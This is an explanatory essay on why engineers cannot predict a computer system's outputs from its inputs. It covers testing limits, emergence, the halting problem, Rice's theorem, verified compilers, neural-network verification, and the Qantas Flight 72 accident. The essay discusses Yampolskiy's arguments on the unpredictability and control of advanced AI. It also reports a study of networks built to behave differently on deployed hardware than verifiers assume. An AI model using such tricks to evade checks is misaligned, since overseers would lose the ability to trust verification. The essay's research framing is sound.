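# Why knowing what goes into a computer system does not tell engineers what will come out

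## What it means to know a system's inputs but not its outputs

A computer system responds to data and commands by following instructions that programmers wrote or, in many recent systems, by using numbers that a training process set. The people who run such a system can often read all of its instructions and record everything that comes in, but they still often cannot predict what it will do or guarantee what it will never do. Flight-control computers, spacecraft, internet networks, social media feeds and chatbots have all surprised the engineers who built them. Computer scientists have studied this difficulty as a problem of testing and proof, safety engineers as a cause of accidents, and philosophers as a question about emergence, and these fields sometimes use the same words to mean different things.

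### The basic terms

A cash machine and the bank records behind it illustrate the basic terms. The system's *input* is anything it receives, including the card, the PIN, the amount requested and a sensor reading that the note tray is empty. For a system that learns from examples, input includes both those examples and whatever a user later types. The *output* is what the system does in response, such as handing over notes or deducting money from an account. In larger systems, output can also include the effects on people and other machines. The *state* is what the system has stored from earlier events, here the balance and the number of wrong PINs so far. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, the machine must keep the card after three wrong PINs and must never pay out more than the balance.

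A system is *deterministic* if the same input in the same state always gives the same output. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) uses the example of a light button, which can have only one result if pressed while the light is off. The same input can give a different output if the state has changed. For example, a deterministic cash machine can give a customer £50 at noon and refuse the same request at one o'clock because her balance has changed.

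Whether a system is deterministic also depends on what the engineer counts as input and behaviour, because determinism is a property of models of a system, not of the physical thing (Lee, 2021, *Determinism*). Suppose two people withdraw money from a joint account at two machines within the same second. If the engineer's model leaves out the exact arrival times, identical requests will seem to produce different results from one day to the next. The same software may be deterministic in a model that includes those times.

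A deterministic system can still be hard to forecast. Garland, James and Bradley (2013), in *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, recorded the processor and memory loads of programs running on Intel-based computers and tried to predict how each record would continue. Some simple programs were easy to predict, but more complex ones, such as gcc, a widely used program that translates source code into machine instructions, were not. They then measured how irregular each record was and compared that with how accurate the forecasts had been, to test their conjecture that complexity can make deterministic forecasts fail in practice. They studied how hard a computer works rather than whether it gives the right answer, but the machines were deterministic throughout.

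### Explaining, predicting and guaranteeing

Suppose the cash machine keeps a customer's card. To *explain* that output, an engineer needs a record of the transaction's input, the machine's state, and the instruction that ran. With a good log, this takes an afternoon. To *predict* whether the machine will keep a card at ten tomorrow, she needs tomorrow's input and state, and she has neither. To *guarantee* that the machine never pays out more than the balance, she needs a justified claim that covers every input, under stated assumptions, such as that the memory works.

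Guaranteeing something about a system's behavior is different from predicting that behavior, though people confuse the two. A guarantee is sometimes easier. Nobody can predict tomorrow's withdrawals, yet a programmer may be able to prove that none of them will exceed the balance, because the proof does not depend on which requests arrive. Conversely, a forecast that the next withdrawal will go through correctly may be right 999,999 times in a million without guaranteeing that the remaining withdrawal will succeed.

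In ordinary usage, "understanding" a system often includes being able to predict what it will do. For *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), researchers asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, without mentioning prediction, and most of them brought it up. The sample is small, but people do tend to assume that an engineer who can explain yesterday's failure knows what will happen next.

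Even explaining an output is hard when the system learned its behaviour from data. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) asked what a victim would have to prove after an accident with, for example, a delivery drone. An expert witness would want the technical documentation and the logs of inputs, outputs and internal states for the minutes around the accident. With all of these, plus the source code, the training data and every number learned in training, the expert may still find it difficult or impossible to work out how they produced a particular decision.

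### Why nobody can try every input

Even a simple system can have too many possible inputs for engineers to guarantee its behavior by testing them all. MIT's *Reading 2* (2025), from a course on software construction, uses the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which are numbers with 32 binary digits. Each can have 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, so there are 2^64 pairs, or about 18 quintillion. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The output here depends only on the two numbers being multiplied. If it also depended on a single stored 32-bit number, engineers would have to test every pair again for each of that number's 4.3 billion values, which would take about 2.5 trillion years.

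In *On the reliability of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated that trying every possible multiplication on a machine at his university would take 30,000 years. The machine worked with 27-bit numbers and did 2^14 multiplications a second. It would only ever perform a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications, but Dijkstra argued that all of them still matter because programmers write "a times b" rather than particular numbers, and they are entitled to do so only if the multiplier is right for any a and b. He concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

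*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them can prove it correct. At a billion tests a second, this takes about four seconds for a function of one 32-bit number, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows.

Testing a sample of inputs does not reliably show how software will handle the rest. Engineers who open and close a refrigerator door a thousand times in a day learn something about the ten-thousandth opening, because hinges wear gradually. Software, according to an MIT course, can work over a broad range of inputs and fail abruptly at a single point. The division flaw in Intel's Pentium chip affected about one division in nine billion, so a tester who tried a billion random divisions would have had roughly one chance in ten of seeing it. In one of the course's exercises,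 a function should report whether 32 true-or-false values are all true, but its loop stops one value short. The answer is wrong only when the first 31 values are true and the last is false. A random test has one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting that input, though a programmer who reads the seven lines of code may spot the mistake in a minute.

Dijkstra argued that engineers who treat a mechanism as a black box can only test it. To show that the cases they haven't tested also work, they must look inside and reason from its structure. He also saw that a program's correctness depends heavily on the quality of each part. If a program has N parts and each is right with probability p, the chance that the whole program is right falls as p^N. A program with a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be right, has about a 37% chance of being right.

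### Where the missing knowledge can lie

A system can fail even when engineers have verified every component and every property they asked for. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, traces such failures in his talk *On Emergent Misbehavior* (2013) to ignorance of three things: all the requirements, all the behaviours of each component, and all the interactions among the components. For practical purposes, it helps to split this list into five places where the knowledge can be missing.

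One reason engineers may not know what a system will do with an input is that they haven't tested it. According to MIT, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4. At the new rocket's speed, a number grew too large for the 16 bits set aside for it, and the software crashed. This kind of overflow happens the same way every time, so a test with the right speeds would have shown it.

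Interactions between parts can also make outputs hard to predict. In the earlier example, the joint account holds £100. Two cash machines each check the balance, find £100 and pay it out before either has recorded the deduction. Either machine would have worked properly alone. Rushby describes the general problem. Engineers verify that A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q. When all three are connected, P fails because something C does, perhaps breaking down, disrupts the interaction between A and B. He says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

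Sometimes a system meets its specification but still fails because nobody wrote down one of the requirements. A cash machine that dispenses the notes before it returns the card can satisfy every written rule and still cause customers to leave their cards behind. Rushby observes that engineers would have found the failure had they tried to verify the missing property. Such properties are easy to miss because they often belong to the whole system and have no meaning for its parts. For example, a self-driving car's first requirement is to avoid collisions, but the concept of a collision does not apply to a brake on its own.

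People's responses are harder to determine because they aren't in any file. If a bank's machines in one town show "temporarily out of cash", customers may hurry to the next town and empty the machines there too. An engineer would not find this by studying the software. Rushby treats people as intelligent components whose actions can frustrate the goals of the whole system, and cites the pilots' actions on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

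Finally, engineers may be unable to predict an output because it comes from a function learned from data. Say the bank adds a fraud detector trained on past withdrawals. No programmer wrote a rule for blocking this particular card, so engineers can't look one up. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give two main reasons why such a function can produce wholly unexpected results. The training data may be sparse in some region (few customers withdraw money at 4 a.m. in a foreign port), and there the function can do almost anything. Or the function may fit the training examples too closely, which is known as overfitting, and go wrong between examples even where they are plentiful. In either case, a tiny change in the input can produce an abrupt change in the output. This applies both to frozen systems, which stopped learning before deployment, and to systems that keep learning.

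The places overlap. Ariane's fatal number was an untested input, and it was also an unwritten assumption about how fast rockets go.

### Emergent behaviour

Engineers often call a problem "emergent" when it comes from the way a system's parts interact. *Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of the whole system that arises from this interaction and belongs to no part alone. The standard example is a traffic jam, which arises from the way many cars affect each other. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a paper from the IET, a British engineering institution, uses nearly this definition and adds that the designers may not have expected the result.

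Emergent properties may be unpredictable, but some writers make unpredictability or surprise part of the definition. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a paper on safety, cites a definition under which emergent properties are unpredictable by nature. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) links emergence to the surprise of an observer who can only learn what will occur by "press play and find out". If emergence requires surprise, a traffic jam on the ring road awkwardly stops being emergent once the traffic office learns to expect it at half past five. Such definitions also rule out predicting emergent behaviour, although safety engineers dispute whether they can predict it.

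In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines such behaviour for systems made of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A feature of the whole system is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting position, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. In strong emergence, by contrast, the whole has causal powers of its own over the parts, an idea Bedau finds uncomfortably like magic.

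Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns are predictable without a simulation. A square of four living cells never changes, because each has three living neighbours and no dead cell beside them has more than two. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows, throws off debris and keeps changing shape. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to learn whether it would grow forever was to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

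Simulation can predict the odds of some outcomes. Running many random starting grids shows how often a "glider", a small pattern that travels across the grid, soon appears, and that frequency gives the odds for the next random grid. But each run covers only one starting position. For an engineer, simulating a program on one input is the same as testing it on that input, so a property that can be checked only by simulation leads back to the 585-year problem.

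Rushby objects that "weak emergence" looks like another name for behaviour that our current theories do not explain. Traffic jams seemed emergent until modellers added a rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slow ones and have to brake. Once a behaviour is explained, he calls it "resultant", meaning that it follows straightforwardly from the parts. On this view, calling a failure emergent shows that somebody's model is weak and reveals little about the system.

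The objection clearly succeeds against definitions that make emergence a matter of ignorance. *The Demystification of Emergent Behavior* (2009) describes one such usage, in which weak emergence means that there is no known way to derive the whole from the parts, though nobody has shown that it cannot be done. Bedau used the term differently. Sixteen years before Rushby's talk, he wrote that the need to simulate does not come from the state of our knowledge, and that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through the steps. Philosophers still argue over whether he can justify this claim. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that his account can only be about what we know, and defends a reading on which it is about the world.

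The two positions differ over what counts as an explanation. The R pentomino has a complete theory, since its rule fits in one sentence, but there is no known shortcut for working out what it will do. Likewise, a traffic model with the braking rule added may explain jams very well and still have to run before anyone learns where the next one will form. So "unexplained" and "derivable only by simulation" mean different things, and Rushby moves from one to the other rather quickly. He has a good case in practice, though, because Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut. For any particular system, then, "emergent" usually means that nobody has found a shortcut yet, and an engineer who writes it in an accident report may only mean that nobody looked. Bedau has a stronger argument for the Game of Life as a whole. Conway proved that its patterns can form a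 general-purpose computer, and it follows from a theorem about computers that no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

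## What can and cannot be proved about a program

The theorem that Bedau used for the Game of Life applies to computer programs in general. No single method can always solve the *halting problem*, which is the task of working out whether any given program, together with its input, will eventually stop. Some software should keep running, such as the software in a cash machine, so engineers also need to know other things about what a program does. For many of these other questions, a method that always gave the right answer would also solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist.

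### The halting argument

Suppose a programmer claims to have solved the halting problem with a program called H, which takes the text of any program and any input and always reports correctly whether that program will stop on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual argument that she must be wrong. The argument uses H as part of a new program, Q, which takes the text of some program P as input. Q first runs H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input. A program can legitimately take its own text as input, just as a program that counts words can count the words in its own source code. If H reports that P would stop, Q goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P would run forever, Q stops.

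The programmer then gives Q its own text as input. If H reports that Q will stop, Q loops forever, and if H reports that Q will loop forever, Q stops, so H is wrong either way. Anyone who could write H could turn it into Q by adding a few lines, so nobody can write an H that is always right.

Textbooks usually credit this argument to the British mathematician Alan Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in his 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers*. Turing wrote about machines that should print digits forever, as a machine for printing pi would, and asked whether another machine could identify those that get stuck after finitely many digits. The American logician Stephen Kleene seems to have had the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in a 1958 book.

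Suppose a machine could tell from any machine's code number whether that machine gets stuck. Turing could then use it to build a machine M that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, treating each as the code for a machine. M discards the machines that get stuck and copies one digit from the output of each of the others: the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. M never gets stuck, because each of these steps is finite. But M has a code number too. When M reaches it, M has to copy a digit of its own output that it has not printed yet, so it gets stuck. This is a contradiction, so no machine can tell for every machine whether it gets stuck.

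Turing went on to prove that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. This question is closer to what engineers often want to know, which is whether a system will ever produce a particular output.

### What the argument leaves open

Any program proposed as H will give a wrong answer, or no answer, about at least one program, but it might still be right about every program that any bank has ever used. Turing wrote in a footnote that people can often settle the question for certain classes of machine, even though there is no general process. He also thought that, for all anyone then knew, people might be able to settle any number of cases if they kept finding new methods.

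For one program with one input, there is always a method that correctly answers whether the program stops, though this is of little practical use. If one method always answers "stops" and another always answers "runs for ever", one of them is right about this program, even if nobody knows which. The theorem is therefore about methods that have to work for all programs, and no single program with a fixed input is undecidable.

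Whatever true axioms mathematicians choose, there will still be programs that run for ever but cannot be proved to do so from those axioms. Suppose there were true axioms from which every such program could be proved to run for ever. A computer could then run any program while also searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never will. This would solve the halting problem, so no such axioms exist.

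The theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states. A deterministic program that receives no further input must therefore either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, an engineer could wait to see which happens. But even a million bits of memory, far less than a modern computer has, have 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so it is more practical to look for a proof.

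### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to almost everything else a program does. *Rice's theorem* is that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no method can always tell whether a program correctly squares numbers. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if", which a simple search can check.

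No checker can always tell whether cash-machine software will ever pay out more than the balance. For any program A and any input, a programmer could write cash-machine software that first runs A on that input in the background and then pays a million pounds to whoever is standing there. This software overpays if A stops, but if A never stops, it never pays out anything. A checker that could always tell whether software ever overpays could therefore always tell whether A stops, and no checker can do that. The same method works for other behavioural properties, with something else in place of the million pounds.

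This rules out a universal bug-finder, a tool that takes any program and any specification and always reports correctly whether they match. It does not prevent engineers from proving that their own cash machine never overpays. They can use a checker that sometimes raises false alarms but never misses a real fault. They can write the software in a restricted language, for example one in which every loop has a fixed limit, so that every program is certain to stop. Or they can write the proof themselves and have a computer check each step. Checking a finished proof is routine and always ends, but finding one may take years.

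### A short program that nobody has a proof for

It can be hard to prove what even a very short program will do. One such program starts with any whole number above zero. It halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until the number is 1, then stops. The *Collatz conjecture*, which no one has proved, is that the program stops for every starting number. From 5 it goes through 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 and 18 from 28, but from 27 it takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way.

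The program could fail to stop in two ways. It might enter a loop that does not contain 1, which anyone who ran it for long enough would notice, or the numbers might grow without end and never repeat. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the second case is what makes the halting problem difficult, because a computer can recognise that a program has stopped or is repeating itself, but it cannot, in general, recognise that a program will go on doing new things for ever.

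David Barina (2025) reported in *Improved Verification Limit for the Convergence of the Collatz Conjecture* that computers had checked every starting number up to 2^71, or about two billion trillion, and found no exceptions. This guarantees that a program that receives only 32-bit numbers will always reach 1, as long as it has enough room to store the large numbers along the way. It doesn't prove the conjecture for starting numbers above 2^71. Evans (2026), in *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture*, quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems."

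A September 2026 manuscript on ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics, claims a partial result. It states that, below any sufficiently large limit, at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, meaning that the number of steps is at most 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the starting number. 27 is not one of these numbers, since it would have to reach 1 within 34 steps. A computer has checked the proof in formal language, but the site lists its acceptance review as still open and the full conjecture as unproved.

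The halting theorem does not explain why the Collatz conjecture is hard, because the conjecture concerns one particular program, and someone may still prove it. In *Unpredictable Iterations* (1972), John Conway showed that no method can settle all questions of this type, in which a program multiplies a number by different fractions depending on its remainder when divided by a fixed number. His result does not settle the Collatz conjecture itself.

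### Computational irreducibility

Collatz's program is also hard to predict in a more everyday way, because no known formula gives the number of steps from 27 without going through them. By the mid-1980s, Stephen Wolfram, a British-American physicist and software entrepreneur, was calling this idea *computational irreducibility*, and he developed it in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). A process is computationally irreducible if, as with weak emergence, no shortcut gives its result with substantially less computation than the process itself uses.

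His favourite example, Rule 30, draws rows of black and white squares, starting from one black square. The colour of each new square depends on the square above it and that square's two neighbours. The new square is black if the one above and to the left is black and the other two are white, or if the one above and to the left is white and at least one of the other two is black. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a personal project site, the middle column passes the standard tests of randomness, and nobody can yet prove whether it ever starts to repeat.

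Rule 90, a very similar rule, has a shortcut. It makes a new square black if exactly one of the squares above-left and above-right is black. Starting from one black square, it produces nested triangles, and anyone can find the colour of a square in the billionth row by comparing the binary digits of two numbers, without drawing the rows in between. The two rules are equally simple to write down, so a rule's simplicity does not guarantee a shortcut to its results. A shortcut may also exist even when running the rule step by step takes a long time.

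One weakness in how people use Wolfram's idea of irreducibility is that it was still a conjecture in 2019, even for his main example, Rule 30. One of the questions he offered prizes for that year was whether finding the nth square of the middle column takes an amount of work that grows at least in proportion to n. Irreducibility also depends on what someone wants to know. Finding the exact colour of one square may need the full computation, but a statement about every row, such as how wide the pattern can be, may follow directly from the rule. Rule 30's pattern spreads by at most one square on each side at each step, so anyone can tell without running it that a square a thousand places from the middle is still white in row 900.

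### Whether a superintelligence must be unpredictable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a much stronger conclusion about artificial intelligence. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims to prove that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person.

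Even taken at face value, this shows only that there is at least one decision she cannot predict. She may get the rest right. If a grandmaster's king is in check and only one legal move is available, a beginner can predict the next move with complete confidence.

It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. If the system is a deterministic program, a person with a copy of it, the same input and enough computing power could run the copy first and see the decision, without being any smarter herself. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy did the thinking, but then his result is about what a person can predict in her head, and engineers do not work that way. The real obstacles would be that running the copy may take a lot of computing power and that tomorrow's input is unknown, and both also apply to ordinary programs such as the one in a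 cash machine.

Yampolskiy's own examples show that someone who cannot predict each of a system's actions can still predict the outcome. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, did not know which moves it would choose, but they knew it would play to win, and it won. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on this odd combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes, and accepts that better-than-random statistical forecasts remain possible. He also cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some computationally irreducible processes can be predicted.

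An engineer may not need to predict what a program will do if she can prove a limit on what it can do. For example, a chess program that picks its moves from a list of legal moves will never move a bishop like a knight. A programmer can prove this by reading the code that makes the list, even if she would lose every game against the program. The proof covers every move the program could make, including those she would never have thought of. Similarly, she can guarantee that a cash machine never overpays without knowing who will use it tomorrow.

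Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible, but this does not follow from the proof. Safety is a limit on what a system does, and a limit can be proved without foreseeing each action. His better argument is that there are many ways to reach a given goal and most of them have harmful side effects, so correctly predicting that a system will reach its goal gives little assurance that it will be safe. This is a serious specification problem, because somebody has to say which ways are unacceptable and build the system so that it cannot take them. A chess program's limits are easy to write because the rules of chess are complete and the program can only choose moves. A system that can write software, send messages and persuade people has many more ways around a limit, which makes the assumptions behind any proof about it harder to defend.

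Yampolskiy also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that there are fundamental limits to verifying that "a particular piece of code" always behaves well without running it. But the theorem behind this claim rules out only a method that works for every program, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular program always behaves well. Such a proof would also be stronger evidence than running the code, which tests only the inputs that someone tried.

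### A compiler with a proof

The best-known proof of this sort is about CompCert, a compiler for most of the programming language C. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. A fault in the compiler can put a fault into a correct program, and the programmer would not find that fault by reading her own code, however carefully. Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, led the development of CompCert and described the proof in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009).

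The theorem is about observable behaviour, which means whether a program stops and which input and output operations it carries out, in what order. Whenever CompCert translates a source program that never does anything the C language leaves undefined (such as reading beyond the end of a list), the resulting machine-level code can observably behave only in ways that the source program could. The theorem does not guarantee that CompCert can translate a given program, that the resulting code will run fast, or that the source program does what its author wanted.

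Rice's theorem implies that no method can always tell whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing, but Leroy only had to prove that CompCert's own translations preserve what a program does. CompCert translates in 14 stages, each of which makes a limited change. For each stage, he defined when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. He then proved that whenever the old program takes a step from matching states, the new one can take steps that lead to another match. Where a stage was hard to prove directly, he used a proved checker. For example, unproved code decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, and a checker then examines the decision. If the check fails, CompCert stops the translation, so a bad decision cannot produce wrong code.

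The proof assistant Coq, software that checks each step of a formal proof, verified the whole argument. The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, roughly three quarters of them proof. The compiler is also practical. In Leroy's tests, the code it generated ran about 12% slower than code generated by gcc at its second optimisation level.

### What random testing found

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, searched for errors in CompCert and a number of ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined operations, so each program has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one version's result differed from the others, its compiler was probably at fault. They could therefore find errors without knowing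 the correct result in advance.

Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and also silently produced wrong code. These compilers included gcc and LLVM. Much of the world's software depends on those two, and thousands of people had already, in effect, tested them by using them.

CompCert had faults too. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to an expression that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's version produced false because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the first part of the compiler, which reads the source code. Leroy's proof did not yet cover that part, but he later extended it to the steps where the bugs had occurred.

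Another fault was in the description of the processor that the proof relied on. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold anything below −32,768. The proof was valid for the processor as Leroy had described it, but he had left out this limit because he expected the next tool in the chain to catch numbers outside it. The tool did catch this one, so no wrong code resulted.

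Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the early 2011 development version of CompCert and found no more wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested for which this was true, and it had none of the faults they found in the optimising stages of all the others. As Dijkstra observed, testing cannot show that bugs are absent, but here the proof covered the optimising stages, and the tests only had to check whether its assumptions were true of a real machine.

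### Verified systems that still failed

Proofs about several computers that work together need more assumptions, because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and any machine can crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of three such systems with published machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

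None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines agree with one another. This is impressive, since such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Eleven bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, a server that crashed while replacing its saved copy of the data could lose that data, because the unverified code did not handle the disk as the proof assumed.

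Three more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require each user's request to take effect exactly once. A bank's software could in theory be proved to meet such a specification and still deduct the same withdrawal twice. The last two bugs were in the verification tools, and one of them could cause a tool to report success after the program that looks for proofs had crashed.

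So the gaps in the engineers' knowledge were in a few fairly predictable places. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at the boundaries between verified and unverified parts, and these tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An engineer with a proof still has to test, but she knows much better where to look for bugs, except those that come from requirements nobody wrote down.

### What engineers can prove about neural networks

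A neural network turns numbers into other numbers by a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, so a basic network always stops after the same amount of work. Turing's argument therefore does not prevent engineers from proving things about it, but proofs are difficult because the calculation is so large and there is no specification of what the network should do.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked neural networks for an experimental system that prevents drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and gives a score to each of five manoeuvres. Each of its 300 internal units passes on a number, or zero if the number is negative. If an engineer knew which units were passing on zero, the network would reduce to linear equations. There are 2^300 possible combinations,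 too many to try, so the Reluplex tool rules out large groups at once. It proved that the networks follow some rules for every input in a stated range, and it found inputs that broke other rules. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general task is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that stays fast as networks grow.

Tools have become far faster since then. Researchers compare them in a yearly competition, whose 2025 results Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues published in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*. The test problems range from the drone networks to image classifiers with millions of weights. In a typical problem, the task is to prove that no small change to the pixels of a particular picture will change its label. The proof covers all of those changes, which are far too many to test, but it applies only to that picture and does not show that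 the original label was right.

The assumptions can fail here as well. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers usually analyze a network's exact arithmetic, while a real computer rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. They built networks that detect such differences and behave differently on the deployed machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks were designed to deceive, so the result does not show that accidental failures are common. But Csmith exposed the same gap in CompCert, where the machine model used in the proof did not quite match the real machine.

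So far, proofs about the type of network behind chatbots cover only very small examples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for one-layer networks that pick the largest number from a short list. Chatbots have billions of weights or more, and they have too many possible inputs to list in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^50 different prompts that are ten pieces long.

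### Why a chatbot has no full specification

A verifier can only prove a property that someone has specified precisely, so a faster verifier would not be enough for a program that answers questions in prose. "Pick the largest number" is a complete specification, but "give a helpful and truthful answer" is not, because there is no precise test of whether an arbitrary paragraph is helpful or true. For pictures, the usual rule is that a small change to the pixels should not change the label. That rule does not work for text, because adding the word "not" to a question should often reverse the answer.

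In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that engineers can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses from its source code. For advanced AI, he lists more than thirty published definitions of control or safety. They include doing what the user intends, doing what people would want after long thought, and not doing "nasty things". A system could satisfy one definition while violating another. He also rejects the idea of a machine that just follows orders precisely, because orders can be ambiguous or conflict. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" probably does not want it to stop in the middle of a motorway.

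Engineers can still prove narrower things about the ordinary software around a chatbot. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to handle customers' requests. The chatbot can propose any payment, but a separate program makes the payments and rejects any that exceed the customer's balance. A programmer can prove that this limit holds whatever the chatbot writes, as long as all payments go through that program. She cannot prove that the chatbot will never give a customer bad advice about a payment within the limit, because no one has written down exactly what counts as bad advice.

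## Qantas Flight 72 and the limits of testing

An airliner's flight-control software, unlike a chatbot, has a detailed specification, and its makers spend years reviewing and testing it. Yet on 7 October 2008 the flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 twice pushed its nose down in level flight, although nothing was wrong with how it was flying. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), that the computers had worked as Airbus designed them to.

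Qantas Flight 72 was carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear weather. At 12:40 local time, one of the aircraft's three air-data units, which supply measurements such as airspeed and altitude to other computers, began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly, reaching 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds.

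The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, an airfield in Western Australia.

### How the false readings got through

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the A330's computers push the nose down when the angle looks dangerously high. Each of the three air-data units supplies its own value, and the computers compare the values 25 times a second.

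For most measurements, the computers simply used the middle one of the three values, so a single wild value had no effect. This did not suit the angle of attack, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the left-hand one. Airbus therefore had the computers use the average of values 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

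- The average could change only at a limited rate.
- If value 1 or value 2 strayed too far from the middle of the three, the computers went on using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If any value stayed too far out for more than one second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers took a fresh average of values 1 and 2. For that one sample, they did not limit the rate of change or check for stray values. The table shows the results for different kinds of error from unit 1.

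| What unit 1 sends | What the computers do |
| --- | --- |
| A false value that persists | Hold the last good average, drop unit 1 after one second, then use units 2 and 3 |
| A value that drifts steadily away | The same, after a brief and minor effect |
| One short spike | Hold the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then carry on as before |
| Several short spikes, all over within 1.2 seconds | The same |
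| Two short spikes, with the second present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first | Accept the second spike as a true value |

In Airbus's simulator reconstruction of the first drop, the true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees. A spike from unit 1 started the 1.2-second hold, and when the hold ended, unit 1 was sending another spike of 50.6 degrees. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26, which would mean a stall, so the computers moved the elevators (the surfaces on the tail that tip the nose up or down) by 10 degrees. Stall protection accounted for four of those degrees, and the other six came from a separate mechanism that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and a high angle of attack.

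A larger error would have done less harm. When the two sensors' readings average more than 30 degrees, the computers switch to a mode without stall protection, which would have left only six degrees of elevator movement. With the other sensor at 2.3 degrees, a spike of 58 degrees would have triggered that switch.

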